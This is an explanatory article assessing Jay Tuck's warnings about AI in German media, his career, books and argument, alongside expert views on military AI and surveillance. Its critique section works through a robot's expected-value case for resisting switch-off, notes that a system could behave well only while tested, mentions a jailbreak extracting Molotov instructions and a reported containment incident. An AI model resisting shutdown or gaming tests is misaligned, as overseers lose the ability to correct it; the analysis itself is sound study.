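# Jay Tuck's warnings about artificial intelligence in the German media

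## Who Jay Tuck is and where he has spoken in Germany

Jay Tuck is an American journalist who worked in German public television for more than thirty years. Since 2016 he has warned German audiences that artificial intelligence (AI, in German *künstliche Intelligenz* or KI) could kill humanity. He made this argument in his book *Evolution ohne uns* ("Evolution without us"), and then at a conference in Hamburg, in interviews, and in paid talks for companies and associations.

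Nearly everything public about his career comes from speaker agencies, the firms that book lecturers for conferences and company events, and they write their biographies to sell bookings. The agencies agree on the outline of his working life, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But the details tend to grow from one biography to the next, and some of them affect how much weight to give his claims about AI.

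Several agencies call Tuck an "AI expert", but none of the biographies credits him with technical work on AI. He studied economics at Antioch College in Ohio and is a reporter by trade. AI Speakers Agency's *Jay Tuck* also mentions a period of IT consulting and some software for media companies, which is about the most technical work in any of the biographies. He learned about AI as a reporter, by visiting places, many of them military, and asking people questions.

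### From Hamburg television to the Gulf Wars

Tuck was born in Brooklyn in 1945 and came to Germany because of the Vietnam War. He did two years of civilian service in Hamburg as a conscientious objector, and he stayed. In 1971 he started freelancing for Norddeutscher Rundfunk (NDR), the public broadcaster for northern Germany and one of the regional stations that form the national network ARD. He first interviewed entertainers, including Johnny Cash and Mick Jagger, and later did investigative work for NDR's political magazine *Panorama* and its counterpart at the Cologne station WDR, *Monitor*. A career timeline from the British agency Champions Speakers lists him as an investigative reporter at NDR from 1973.

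He went on to report from Kuwait and Iraq in both Gulf Wars. Newer biographies add Ukraine and the American aircraft carrier USS Truman.

London Speaker Bureau's *Jay Tuck*, a German-language biography, credits him with "militärische Sicherheitsfreigaben" (military security clearances) in eight countries, though no agency names them. The bureau's other version of the text, apparently older since it doesn't mention Ukraine, uses "Genehmigungen" (permits) instead. A security clearance means that a government has vetted someone to handle its secrets, while a permit may be no more than the accreditation a war reporter needs to enter a base. For a foreign journalist, a permit seems much more likely. AI Speakers Agency goes further and advertises "exclusive access to classified intelligence".

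After leaving ARD, Tuck founded Airtime Dubai, a media company in the United Arab Emirates (in 2004, according to Champions Speakers). There he produced a weekly technology magazine for Al Jazeera's Arabic channel. According to A-Speakers' *Jay Tuck*, another agency biography, he made more than 250 half-hour programmes for the broadcaster, which would be about five years of weekly episodes. He had therefore covered technology for a general audience for some time before he wrote about AI.

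### What he did at Tagesthemen

Tuck's best-known credential is his senior post at Tagesthemen, ARD's late-evening news programme, but speakers' agencies describe the job differently. London Speaker Bureau calls him "Redaktionsleiter" (head of the editorial team) in one version of its profile and "Nachrichtenchef" (news director) in the other. Premium Speakers, the agency with the most material on him, calls him "head of" the programme, but "editor-in-chief" in its one-line description for search engines. AI Speakers Agency uses both "News Editor" and "Foreign Editor" on the same page. CSA Speakers' *Jay Tuck* calls him "Executive Director at ARD", which suggests a position in the network's management but is probably a garbled "executive news director".

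"News director" is the best-supported title. It appears in the description of Tuck's Hamburg conference talk, which he presumably supplied or at least approved, and which IslamiCity's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reposted. "Nachrichtenchef" is the same title in German. Champions Speakers, the only agency that dates the job, lists him as executive news editor at ARD from 1990 and "Executive News Director, Tagesthemen" from 1995. "Redaktionsleiter" is close enough to be a looser name for the same work. "Editor-in-chief" has the weakest support, since even Premium Speakers leaves it out of the biography itself.

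All of these versions probably go back to Tuck's own account, and a staff list from ARD would be better evidence. They differ on his rank, but all of them give him editorial responsibility at one of Germany's main news programmes.

### The books, and when they came out

Tuck first wrote about dangerous technology long before he turned to AI, in a book on the Soviet effort to obtain Western computers and other restricted equipment. The German edition, *Die Computer-Spione* ("The Computer Spies"), was subtitled "The secret trade in NATO technology", and London Speaker Bureau dates it to 1984. The English title was *High-Tech Espionage*, and the agencies say the book appeared in fourteen countries.

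A sequel, *Direktorat T*, took its name from the KGB department that collected foreign science and technology. According to London Speaker Bureau's older biography of Tuck, the Soviet ambassador tried to stop the book's publication in Germany, and the foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, replied that Germany did not ban books. The story may well be true, though no other agency repeats it. It fits Tuck's journalism, which covered secret services, weapons and what states do with a technological lead. He brought those interests with him when he turned to AI.

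That turn came with Tuck and Fuhrer's *Evolution ohne uns* (2016), subtitled "Wird Künstliche Intelligenz uns töten?" ("Will artificial intelligence kill us?"). The agencies muddle the publication date, but the library record confirms that Plassen, a publisher in the Bavarian town of Kulmbach, released the 336-page book in 2016. The record also lists a co-author, Armin Fuhrer, whom the agencies omit.

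CSA Speakers dates the book to 2017, for no apparent reason. Champions Speakers dates it to 2021, evidently mistaking a revised and expanded paperback for the first edition. The e-book of that revised edition, Tuck's *Evolution ohne uns* (2021), went on sale on 18 February 2021 under the name of Plassen's parent company, Börsenmedien.

CSA Speakers says Tuck spent three years on research, interviewing drone pilots, intelligence sources, futurists and Silicon Valley specialists. If that is right, he began around 2013, and both editions were finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Tuck was writing about AI in drones, surveillance and automated share trading, at a time when hardly any of his readers had ever held a conversation with a machine.

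Tuck's second book on the subject is *KI und der moderne Krieg* ("AI and modern warfare"). Premium Speakers gives the full subtitle, which translates as "How artificial intelligence can defeat the Russian army". London Speaker Bureau and Champions Speakers both date the book to 2023, though the agencies are the only source for the date. Those that name a publisher name Econ. The tone changed markedly from the 2016 book, whose title raised the possibility that AI would kill everyone, to this one, whose subtitle presents AI as a means for one side to win a war.

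### Talks, interviews and articles

The list in Premium Speakers' *Jay Tuck* is the nearest thing to a catalogue of his press coverage, but it is rough. It consists of headings, some with a year, and at least two names are misspelt, including "Java Speaktrum" for the programmers' magazine *Java Spektrum*. Often the heading is only a magazine's name, so readers cannot tell whether Tuck wrote the piece, gave an interview or was its subject.

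Three items come from elsewhere. The first is the talk in Hamburg, Tuck's *Artificial intelligence*, whose title continues "it will kill us". The second is an article on CIO.de, a German site for IT managers, with a headline that is almost the subtitle of the book. The third is a podcast interview from 2018. Put in order of date, the AI-related items look like this:

| Date | Outlet or event | Format | Subject | What is public |
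|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Diplomatisches Magazin* (for diplomats) | Press piece | Not stated | Magazine and year only |
| 2016 | *Der Aktionär* (for investors) | Press piece | Not stated | Magazine and year only |
| By 31 January 2017 | TEDxHamburgSalon | Talk | AI as a threat to human life | Full video |
| 2017 | *Der Kriminalist* (for police detectives) | Press piece | Not stated | Magazine and year only |
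| 2017 | *Java Spektrum* (for programmers) | Book review | Presumably *Evolution ohne uns* | Heading only |
| 2018, probably 9 March | Awakened Humanity | Podcast, 51 minutes | Opportunities and threats of AI | Full recording |
| 2019 | "Trends" | Interview | Not stated | Heading only |
| Undated | CIO.de | Article | Whether AI will one day kill us | Headline and photo caption |
| Undated | *Duvenstedter Kreisel* (local, Hamburg) | Interview | Not stated | Heading only |
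| Undated | Clip Clutch | Interview | Not stated | Heading only |
| Undated | "Hamburger Unternehmer" ("Hamburg entrepreneurs") | Press piece | "Curse or blessing", presumably AI | Heading only |

The TEDx talk has no firm date. IslamiCity's copy is marked "Published on Jan 31, 2017", which could be the date of the video or of the repost, so the talk took place no later than that. The copy's description calls *Evolution ohne uns* his latest book, so 2016 or January 2017 is a fair guess. Local organisers ran the event themselves, using the format of the American TED conferences, though the agencies often call it a TED talk.

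The title of the talk also varies between sources. The original video's title is a flat prediction, "it will kill us". IslamiCity changed it back to the question from the book, and AI Speakers Agency changed it to "It Will Kill Us All". None of these titles shows how certain Tuck himself is.

"Interview Trends 2019" could be an interview in a magazine called *Trends*, which need not be German, or an interview about the trends of 2019. The Awakened Humanity Podcast's *#01 Interview with Jay Tuck* (2018) belongs only loosely to the German record, since its episode notes are in English and the show was new, with Tuck as its first guest. The only part of the CIO.de article still visible is the picture page of CIO's *KI*, which shows Tuck beside a "killer drone" at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. The photo is credited to Tuck and looks like material from the research for the book. The article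 probably dates from around the time the book came out.

The 2016 entry for *Der Aktionär* is weaker evidence of outside interest than it seems, because Börsenmedien, the company behind Tuck's publisher Plassen, also publishes the magazine.

Premium Speakers lists a *Playboy* report on the G20 summit too, which by its heading had nothing to do with AI.

According to his biographies, Tuck has written for large outlets over his career, including *Stern*, *Focus*, *Die Welt* and *Die Zeit*. None of these four appears on the press list, where the dated German items come from magazines for diplomats, investors, detectives and programmers. He also reached at least one Hamburg neighbourhood.

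Although Tuck spent his working life in television, no agency lists a German talk show or radio programme on which he discussed AI. The broadcast interview on the A-Speakers page is from TRT, the Turkish state broadcaster, and is dated "01-06-2023". Next to it is a video from the Sónar festival in Istanbul. The German channel ZDF showed a film of his, a documentary on the ruling family of Abu Dhabi. An agency with a clip from a big German talk show would surely put it at the top of the page, so the absence of one is some evidence that he made no such appearance. It is far from proof, since no agency claims that its list is complete and a short radio interview could easily be left out.

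Much of his speaking in Germany has happened outside the media. The agencies print endorsements that appear to come from past hosts, including the High-Tech Press Club and the Alster Business Club in Hamburg, the asset manager Aramea and the health insurer Viactiv. A-Speakers mentions the Hamburg Chamber of Commerce, and Premium Speakers mentions a German army officers' academy in Hamburg. Premium Speakers also says that some of his talks on police work are open only to people with government identification. Talks like these leave no public record, and they may well outnumber the entries in the table.

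The topics agencies advertise for Tuck have also changed. The CSA Speakers page, which still presents *Evolution ohne uns* as his current book, begins its list with "Artificial Intelligence - Humanity's Most Serious Challenge" and "How Dangerous is Autonomous AI?". The Premium Speakers entry, last updated in October 2026, lists six topics: warfare, health, police work, farming, the stock market and fake news. Human extinction is no longer among them, and the health talk is titled "Saving Lives by the Millions". AI Speakers Agency still advertises him under the older heading, "Humanity's most serious challenge".

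## The argument that AI will escape human control

By the summer of 2019, the video of Tuck's Hamburg talk had more than 2.7 million views on YouTube, according to WVXU, a public radio station in Cincinnati. Although the station is American, not German, its announcement of an interview with Tuck has the most concise statement of his conclusion: "There is no guarantee that we will always be Darwin's Darling." He means that evolution has favoured humans so far but may favour something else next.

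How Tuck gets there is harder to pin down. An outline of his steps has to rest on short public descriptions, mostly in other people's words, and not on the text of the book or a transcript of the talk. These descriptions contain no definition of AI, and they don't settle whether he thinks AI rewrites its own program. The fullest is the text beside the video on the subtitling site Amara, which the organisers of the event may well have written. Put together with the radio notice, it gives roughly this argument:

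1. AI is already here, and it is changing the world at great speed.
2. It is self-learning, so it acquires abilities that nobody programmed into it.
3. Most AI systems can't explain their results, so their makers can't fully follow them.
4. Companies and countries are competing over AI, so they will let it make decisions anyway.
5. Evolution favours the more capable, and humans won't always be the more capable.
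6. AI could therefore displace humanity, and perhaps kill it.

The claim about speed, the evolutionary claim and the conclusion come from WVXU. The claims about self-learning, missing explanations and competition come from the Amara text. Every "so" and the phrase "more capable" are reconstructions, because neither text presents the claims as an argument.

The only example in either text comes from the talk, in which, WVXU reported, Tuck describes large technology companies, American defence contractors and the US government working together on robots that could later cause problems for all sides of a conflict. The details are missing, but perhaps the technology company supplies the learning software, the contractor builds a machine that can survive a battlefield, and the government pays for both and decides where to send the result. The company would not know what the robot will meet in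 the field, and the army would not know how the software arrived at its behaviour. The robot could then meet a situation that its training never covered and do something that none of the partners intended.

The phrase "all sides" is odd because an ordinary weapon is a problem for the people it is aimed at. A robot could also become a problem for its owner if the enemy captures or copies it, which has happened with many weapons and involves no loss of human control, or if it stops doing what its owner wants. WVXU's summary does not make clear which of these Tuck means. Only the second helps the extinction argument, and even that is only a dangerous malfunction. An army whose robots fire on its own troops has every reason to switch them off, and nothing in the example prevents it from doing so.

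### Learning from data and rewriting a program

"Self-learning" is a fair description of modern AI, but people can easily misunderstand it to mean software that rewrites itself. O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0* describes machine learning as programming by example. Developers collect examples of what the program should and shouldn't do, label them, and train a model until it performs correctly on new inputs.

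Training is arithmetic. A simple example is a model with one adjustable number, *w*, which multiplies its input. The developers want the model to turn 2 into 6, but *w* starts at 1, so the model's answer is 2. The squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The training program works out how the error changes as *w* changes (here the slope is −16) and moves *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 1 to 2.6, the answer becomes 5.2, and the squared error falls to 0.64. After a few more rounds, *w* is very close to 3, although no developer entered that value.

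A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of such numbers, called weights, but works on the same principle. People wrote the rule that adjusts the weights, and training doesn't alter that rule. In most products the company also freezes the weights before release, so the chatbot doesn't keep changing itself while customers use it.

A program that rewrote itself would change its own instructions, perhaps including the rule by which it learns, and then run the new version. If each version were better at this than the last, people could quickly lose track of it. This alarming possibility doesn't follow from the fact that AI learns.

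AI already helps people to build AI systems. Holger Hoos, a professor of AI methodology at RWTH Aachen University, works on automated machine learning, in which a higher-level system makes technical choices that would otherwise require a trained expert. In Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), the transcript of a briefing for journalists, Hoos said that OpenAI and other large developers already use such methods to improve their systems. The blogger mickmel, in *AI is improving itself*, quotes OpenAI's description of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". By this, OpenAI meant that its staff used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

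If Tuck means that AI learns from data, he was right in 2016, but that isn't alarming on its own. If he means that AI rewrites its own program with no one involved, he was wrong about how AI systems generally worked in 2016. AI now does a lot of the programming, but people are still very much involved.

### What it means that nobody can read a trained network

Tuck's claim that the makers can't follow their systems is better supported. Engineers can print out every weight in a network. In the example above, the printout would be informative, since a weight of 3 means "multiply by three". But in a network with billions of weights, each one contributes a little to a huge number of answers, and no single number stands for a rule like "stop when ordered to". Researchers can trace some of what goes on inside, but they can't fully explain why a model gave one answer and not another.

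Hoos said at the 2025 briefing that even the people who train these systems usually don't know exactly what the systems can and can't do. They find out by testing, and the tests produce surprises. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on the ethics of generative AI at the University of Stuttgart, described one to the same journalists. His group trained a language model on wrong answers, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and then asked the model about itself. It described its own behaviour as deceptive, although none of its training examples had contained such a statement. Hagendorff also used one AI system to get another to break its safety rules. GPT-5, then a week old, held up well overall, but he still got instructions for making Molotov cocktails out of it.

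Chatbots will now explain any answer on request, which few systems could do in 2016. But the explanation is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer, so Tuck's point still partly holds. Many models also write out their working before they answer, which gives developers a partial view of the process. Hagendorff raised the possibility that further training will lead models to work in a notation of their own instead of English, which developers would be unable to read.

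In Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), the transcript of an earlier briefing, two German researchers gave nearly opposite views on how much transparency matters for controlling AI. Hoos wanted a completely transparent development process because companies were building a technology with great influence on society behind closed laboratory doors. Jessica Heesen, who works on media ethics and the philosophy of technology at the University of Tübingen, was sceptical of calls for transparency. She said that her desk lamp worked even though she couldn't explain exactly how. In her view, people need technology that experts can check, with standard procedures before it goes on sale.

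Heesen is right that reading a system and controlling it are different things, though the lamp is not a great comparison, since any electrician could explain a lamp and nobody can explain a large network that way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did to patients. Testing a system from the outside can also be enough, provided it behaves in use as it did in the test. Tuck needs a reason to think it won't. Unreadability makes such a failure harder to spot in advance, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect one.

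### Is "evolution" an argument here?

The title of Tuck's book and the line about Darwin both refer to evolution, which raises the question of whether evolution supports the argument. Natural selection can happen without anyone planning it, as long as individuals differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and some of those differences lead to more offspring in their environment.

Some of this applies well to AI. AI models differ in design, training data and behaviour. Developers carry successful methods, code and sometimes weights into the next model, which is a kind of inheritance. Customer demand and test scores determine which lines continue. In *Die Evolution in der KI*, a German magazine column, Gabor (2021) applies the idea to the whole field, arguing that AI research advances best when many groups try things without a common plan, and that people can see which approach outperformed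 the others only afterwards.

But people do the selecting here. They keep the models that are useful to them and drop the rest, which is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Breeding can go badly wrong (some dogs can hardly breathe), and a company that selects for models that seem helpful may end up with models that aren't. Still, no breed of dog has displaced its breeders. For AI systems to displace humans as the Darwin line suggests, they would have to copy themselves without anyone's permission and then compete with people for things both need, such as energy and land. Evolution doesn't by itself produce either condition, so Tuck would have to show that both would arise.

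Evolution has no general preference for intelligence either, and bacteria thrive without it. Calling humans evolution's darling makes sense if success means power over other species, but humans do poorly if it means numbers or time on Earth.

A better evolutionary argument treats organisations as the competitors, and the Amara text comes near it by mentioning companies and countries that compete with one another. If a company that lets AI make its decisions grows faster than one that insists on human approval, cautious companies shrink or copy their rivals, and control passes to machines although nobody chose that outcome. This could happen even if AI doesn't reproduce or want anything. However, laws can change which companies win, so the argument gives a reason to worry about competition but doesn't show that losing control is inevitable.

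"Evolution" is a decent analogy for how AI improves, but it adds very little to the case for expecting human extinction.

### From "more capable" to "will kill us"

The argument is weakest between its last two steps. A more capable system does not necessarily have an aim that conflicts with human survival. Even if it has one, it also needs the means to act on it, and people have to fail to stop it.

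The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a better comparison than Darwin's darling. According to the publisher's summary of the German edition of his book *Superintelligenz*, humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people in nearly every important field) much as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. People don't generally hate gorillas, but they clear the forests gorillas live in to serve their own purposes. The comparison shows how an AI could harm humans without malice, but it doesn't explain why an AI built by humans would have purposes that harm them so badly.

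The best way to repair the argument is to start from a badly specified goal. The developers of Tuck's robot might have trained it to destroy as many enemy positions as possible because that was easy to measure, even though they wanted to win the war and then stop. If they ordered it to stand down at a ceasefire, obeying would lower its score.

Suppose a robot gets 100 points for finishing a job, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it doesn't resist, its expected score is 80 points. If it can reliably prevent the switch-off, it gets 100 points minus any it loses by resisting. Resisting therefore gives a higher expected score if it loses the robot fewer than 20 points, or more generally fewer than *pV*, where *p* is the chance of being switched off and *V* is the value of finishing. The robot needs only a goal and the ability to plan ahead for this, not hatred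 or a survival instinct.

Resisting human control is a bad plan for a weak AI system, because people will notice and retrain it. Resistance becomes less risky as the system gets better at hiding things, persuading people or copying itself to other machines. Tests might also mislead, because a system that could tell when people were testing it would score best by behaving well until the test was over.

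Developers could try to remove the robot's incentive to resist by awarding the same 100 points for accepting a switch-off. This works in theory, but if they award more than 100, the robot has a reason to provoke someone into switching it off. A more basic objection is that today's language models don't obviously maximise any single score, so the calculation may describe them badly. A robot that ignored a ceasefire would be horrific, but it would be far from ending humanity, which would require a system able to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

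Some researchers think that future systems will be able to escape human control. In acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten“* (2025), a German transcript of an interview, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods would end all life on Earth. Much like Tuck, he warns that if people build machines that are better than humans in every respect, without knowing what they are doing, it probably won't go well. Some well-known scientists share the worry. The German writer Karl von Wendt, interviewed by Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, pointed to warnings from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Their standing is a good reason to take the question seriously, though it doesn't fill in the missing steps in the argument.

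Heesen dismissed the scenario in the 2023 briefing. Her example was an AI that, when asked for a lung cancer remedy, sets about killing everyone, since without people there is no lung cancer. She called this completely unrealistic science fiction and wondered why a superintelligence would be malicious. Her objection is persuasive against the lung cancer story, but the repaired argument doesn't require such a misunderstanding, or any malice. Heesen also granted that AI systems have a certain autonomy and can get out of control, for instance through feedback loops. She treated this as a product safety question to which the law already has answers.

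With the repair, Tuck's argument supports the claim that a sufficiently capable AI *could* kill everyone, but it falls far short of supporting the claim in his talk's title that AI *will* kill everyone.

### Where the German researchers disagreed

The two briefings from Science Media Center Germany, which puts journalists in touch with scientists, dealt with much the same issues as Tuck's argument. The experts' positions were not those one might expect, though none of these researchers was responding to Tuck.

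The first took place on 1 December 2023, a day after the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release, and dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hoos defined as AI that equals or exceeds people in every intellectual ability. Kristian Kersting, who works on machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt, didn't expect AGI in the foreseeable future and thought the tasks, such as baking a pizza, were far too difficult. Hoos agreed that AGI was still a long way off, but he wanted to ban research aimed at creating it, as Germany bans human cloning. He thought society was nowhere near ready to handle AGI responsibly, and he expected extreme inequality and a loss of purpose once machines could do every job, but the risk of extinction played little part in his reasoning.

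Marcus Liwicki of Luleå University of Technology in Sweden came closest to sharing Tuck's worry. He described OpenAI's three-stage plan for making AI follow human values. People first correct the model's answers, then AI helps people make better judgements, and eventually AI does the research on both steps. Liwicki said that if developers take people out of this process, AI could develop in ways that no longer reflect human values, although he thought this was still rather far-fetched. Heesen objected to the talk of "human values", since right-wing populists have human values too. She also suspected that the idea of an evil superintelligence was good marketing for OpenAI, which could supply both the dangerous AI and the tools to control it.

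By August 2025 the debate had shifted to whether AI could build better AI. Hoos told Science Media Center Germany that language models had serious problems writing correct, secure and efficient code, and that he saw no way for more scale or gradual improvement to give them rigorous logical reasoning. Michael Franke, a linguist at the University of Tübingen, also expected AGI to need deep conceptual changes. He said that a person who knows chess can learn an invented piece from two or three examples, while a language model trained on chess would need almost complete retraining.

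Hagendorff disagreed with both. He accepted the weaknesses but thought his colleagues paid too little attention to the trend. If it continued, machine-written code would one day be clearly better than human code, and programming agents might create other agents, each cleverer than its maker. He called this speculative and said it was barely observable at the time.

Hagendorff's position on reasoning has held up much better. A few weeks before the briefing, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and models have since gone well beyond competition problems. Hoos's forecast is hard to reconcile with either development.

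Hoos expected less from language models than Hagendorff did, but he wanted to outlaw research aimed at AGI. Hagendorff saw no need yet for the state to organise safety testing, because he thought the dangers were probably still too small. Expecting rapid progress and sharing Tuck's alarm therefore don't necessarily go together.

### AI-written code and containment in 2026

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), a Decrypt article, reported Google DeepMind's October 2026 account of how far AI was building AI in its own laboratory. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, by DeepMind's count, although AI was writing most of the company's production code, which sounds like the self-writing software of the alarming scenario. The company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But in an interview that The News International reported at the end of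 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

DeepMind's 88% is good evidence against the idea that AI already develops itself unaided, at least in that laboratory. It's weaker evidence that people are in control, because they can steer a change without understanding it, and a programmer who approves hundreds of changes a week may not check any of them carefully. The share could also fall quickly. And the figure covers only ordinary program code, which people can at least read if they take the time, and not the weights.

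An incident at OpenAI bears more directly on escape. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. A leading developer's disclosure of its own containment failure makes it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction. But people also noticed the problem, stopped the work and changed the rules, and Tuck's argument depends on their being unable to do so.

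How reassuring the pause is depends on what the model could have done to prevent it. Stopping a system that doesn't resist is fairly easy, but the repaired argument is about systems that can resist or hide. According to the same account, OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and its strongest models now continually test the containment. The company also reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but someone must first notice the problem and give the order.

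## The argument about surveillance, intelligence agencies and weapons

Tuck's other argument holds even if AI never escapes human control. States already use AI to watch people, search data about them and choose whom to attack, and an AI that obeys perfectly makes them better at all three.

Tuck has a stronger basis for these warnings than for his warnings about extinction, because he did research on site. According to the Amara text, he did research for *Evolution ohne uns* at American drone bases, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. Premium Speakers says he researched his later book on the battlefields of Ukraine. But the public summaries of his work list these places and leave out what he learned there, including anything about the intelligence agencies.

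Tuck may well be reporting when he describes drones and surveillance, but he is inferring when he warns of robots that cause trouble for all sides or machines that kill everyone. A drone pilot can tell a reporter how a strike works, who gives the order and how long the crew watches a house first. An intelligence source can describe a search program, though the reporter can rarely check the description. Neither source can observe what AI will do in twenty years.

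The CIO photo shows Tuck beside a "killer drone" at Holloman Air Force Base. The drone is probably a Predator or a Reaper, since Holloman has trained crews for both. These drones need a crew on the ground, and a person fires the missile. Tuck could therefore learn a lot there about killing by remote control, but not much about machines that decide for themselves.

### What one aerial camera can see

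A reporter touring drone bases in those years would very likely have heard of ARGUS-IS, a surveillance camera from DARPA, the US military's research agency, though none of the summaries names it or any other surveillance camera. Popular Science (2013) reported that it combines 368 imaging chips, like those in mobile phones, to produce video of 1.8 billion pixels. It covers 15 square miles from 17,500 feet (about 5.3 km).

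Fifteen square miles is about 38.8 million square metres. Dividing this by 1.8 billion pixels gives 0.0216 square metres per pixel, a square with sides of about 15 cm. Gizmodo's *Watch the World's Highest Resolution Drone-Mounted Camera in Action* puts the smallest visible object at six inches, also about 15 cm.

Seen from directly above, an adult's head and shoulders measure perhaps 45 by 30 cm, or six pixels, which is too few to recognise anyone. But the camera can follow those six pixels down the street, and the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, pointed out that the system stores its video as well as streaming it. An analyst could run the recording backwards from an explosion to the house the bomber came from, and might then get a name from the address.

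Tuck made a similar point about ordinary video in April 2025, at a police trade fair in Leipzig that was closed to the public. The Austrian Interior Ministry's magazine *Öffentliche Sicherheit* (2025) reported him as saying that AI makes it possible to trace people and vehicles back through recordings. He is right, provided a camera recorded them. One ARGUS-IS would cover about a twentieth of Hamburg, and only while the aircraft was flying and clouds did not block its view.

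### Daniela Klette and the police

His main example in Leipzig was Daniela Klette, whom the police had sought for more than thirty years as a suspected terrorist of the far-left Red Army Faction. Facial recognition picked her out of a huge number of photos, although she no longer looked like her wanted posters. In her flat the police found a Kalashnikov, a submachine gun, an anti-tank grenade, €240,000 in cash and more than a kilo of gold. Premium Speakers adds that a journalist identified her with software that is "prohibited for police work in Germany".

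The journalist was Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat, who ran old photos of Klette through PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces, and found recent pictures of her with a dance group in Berlin. The agency also credits facial recognition with her arrest in February 2024, but that is more doubtful, since the police attributed the arrest to a tip from the public.

The claim about the ban was essentially right at the time. Aussiedlerbote's *LKA chief wants a debate on facial recognition software* reported that de Vries, the head of Lower Saxony's state criminal police, wanted to search the internet for the faces of suspects who faced more than a year in prison. There was then no legal basis for this, which in Germany amounts to a ban. The police need a statute for any serious intrusion into people's rights, and searching through millions of strangers' faces is surely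 a serious intrusion.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places to a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Police use of facial recognition on recorded images can be legal under certain conditions.

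De Vries wanted the police to develop their own software, partly because private suppliers don't disclose where they store data or which images they trained on. That would address the suppliers' secrecy, but it may not get around the European ban, because software can hardly compare a face with the whole internet unless somebody has already collected the other faces.

German law may also have changed. In 2025 the interior ministry drafted a law to let federal police compare suspects' faces with online pictures. The Premium Speakers page still mentioned the ban in October 2026, so it is worth checking what became of the draft before repeating the claim.

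Face searches also produce false matches. Suppose a search engine holds a billion faces and confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. A search for one fugitive would then bring up about a thousand innocent people. A journalist can take the time to rule them out, but police who act on a false match may raid the wrong flat. The Klette case is good evidence that the software can find people, but much weaker evidence that routine police use would be safe.

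In Leipzig, Tuck also overstated how well AI can identify people by their gait. According to the ministry's magazine, he said it works as well as a fingerprint. But boots, an injured knee or a heavy bag can change a person's gait without changing their fingerprints.

Tuck was more cautious about data. He told an audience of police officers that AI depends on a constant supply of new data but that somebody has to control it. He compared policing with medical research, where data protection also keeps a lot of personal information out of use. These remarks were moderate compared with his best-known title, "it will kill us".

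### How much a weapon decides for itself

An attack has several steps. Someone or something has to search for targets, identify them, track them, rank them, decide to fire and steer the weapon. Grünwald and Kehl (2020), in *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a study for the German parliament's technology assessment office, found that machines already did many of these steps, while people still selected the target and released the weapon in most cases. With some simplification, their examples fall into three groups:

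| Type | What people do | What the machine does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | Choose the target and fire | Flies, navigates and may return if the radio link fails | Most armed drones |
| Partly automated | Switch it on and set its limits | Finds and attacks a narrow class of targets | Germany's MANTIS and Israel's Iron Dome (air defence), Israel's Harpy drone |
| Autonomous in the strict sense | Assign a task | Pursues it in a complex environment and copes with surprises | None in 2020 |

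People disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist because they define them differently. The Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, searches an area for radar signals and dives onto their source without anyone approving the particular target. If an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, armies have had them for about thirty years. Grünwald and Kehl used a stricter definition and concluded that there were none yet. They also noted that governments tend to choose the definition that suits their negotiating position, since the definition may determine which weapons a treaty would ban.

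Autonomy appeals to militaries because the weapon needs no radio link and doesn't have to wait for a human to react. Kreowski and Lye write in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs* that full autonomy is technically a software update, and that manufacturers may already have installed it in various drones without activating it. If so, a ban would be very hard to police. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell an autonomous drone from one that looks identical and differs only in its code.

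### Killer robots and target lists

Some German-speaking critics of military AI think the image of the killer robot distracts from what armies do. Hans-Jörg Kreowski and Aaron Lye, writing for the German civil rights group Humanistische Union, argue that battle-management systems matter at least as much as drones but get little public attention. These systems combine sensor data, compare the strength of two forces and suggest plans.

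Schwarz (2020), a political theorist, makes a similar objection in *Silicon Valley zieht in den Krieg*, published in a journal for computer professionals. She considers the reality less spectacular than the Terminator and perhaps more dangerous. Her example is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 because its drones were collecting enormous amounts of data. Machine learning searches the data for possible targets, and a person then decides whether to attack.

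That person may have too little time or information to make a real decision. Schwarz argues that people can only take responsibility for a decision if they are free to refuse, know enough to judge the consequences and have time to think. In a review of a book by Anthony King, Alnajar gives the example of Gospel, an Israeli system that raised the number of targets from between 50 and 100 a year to 100 a day. A single team working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target, where it once had several days. Israel can use more than one team, but a reviewer in a hurry will still tend to accept the system's recommendations, which makes human approval a formality.

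In her article, Schwarz called military AI primitive and expected it to stay that way for a long time, but AI has since become far better at interpreting images. Her harder cases are still difficult, because a picture may not show whether a man has changed sides or is about to surrender.

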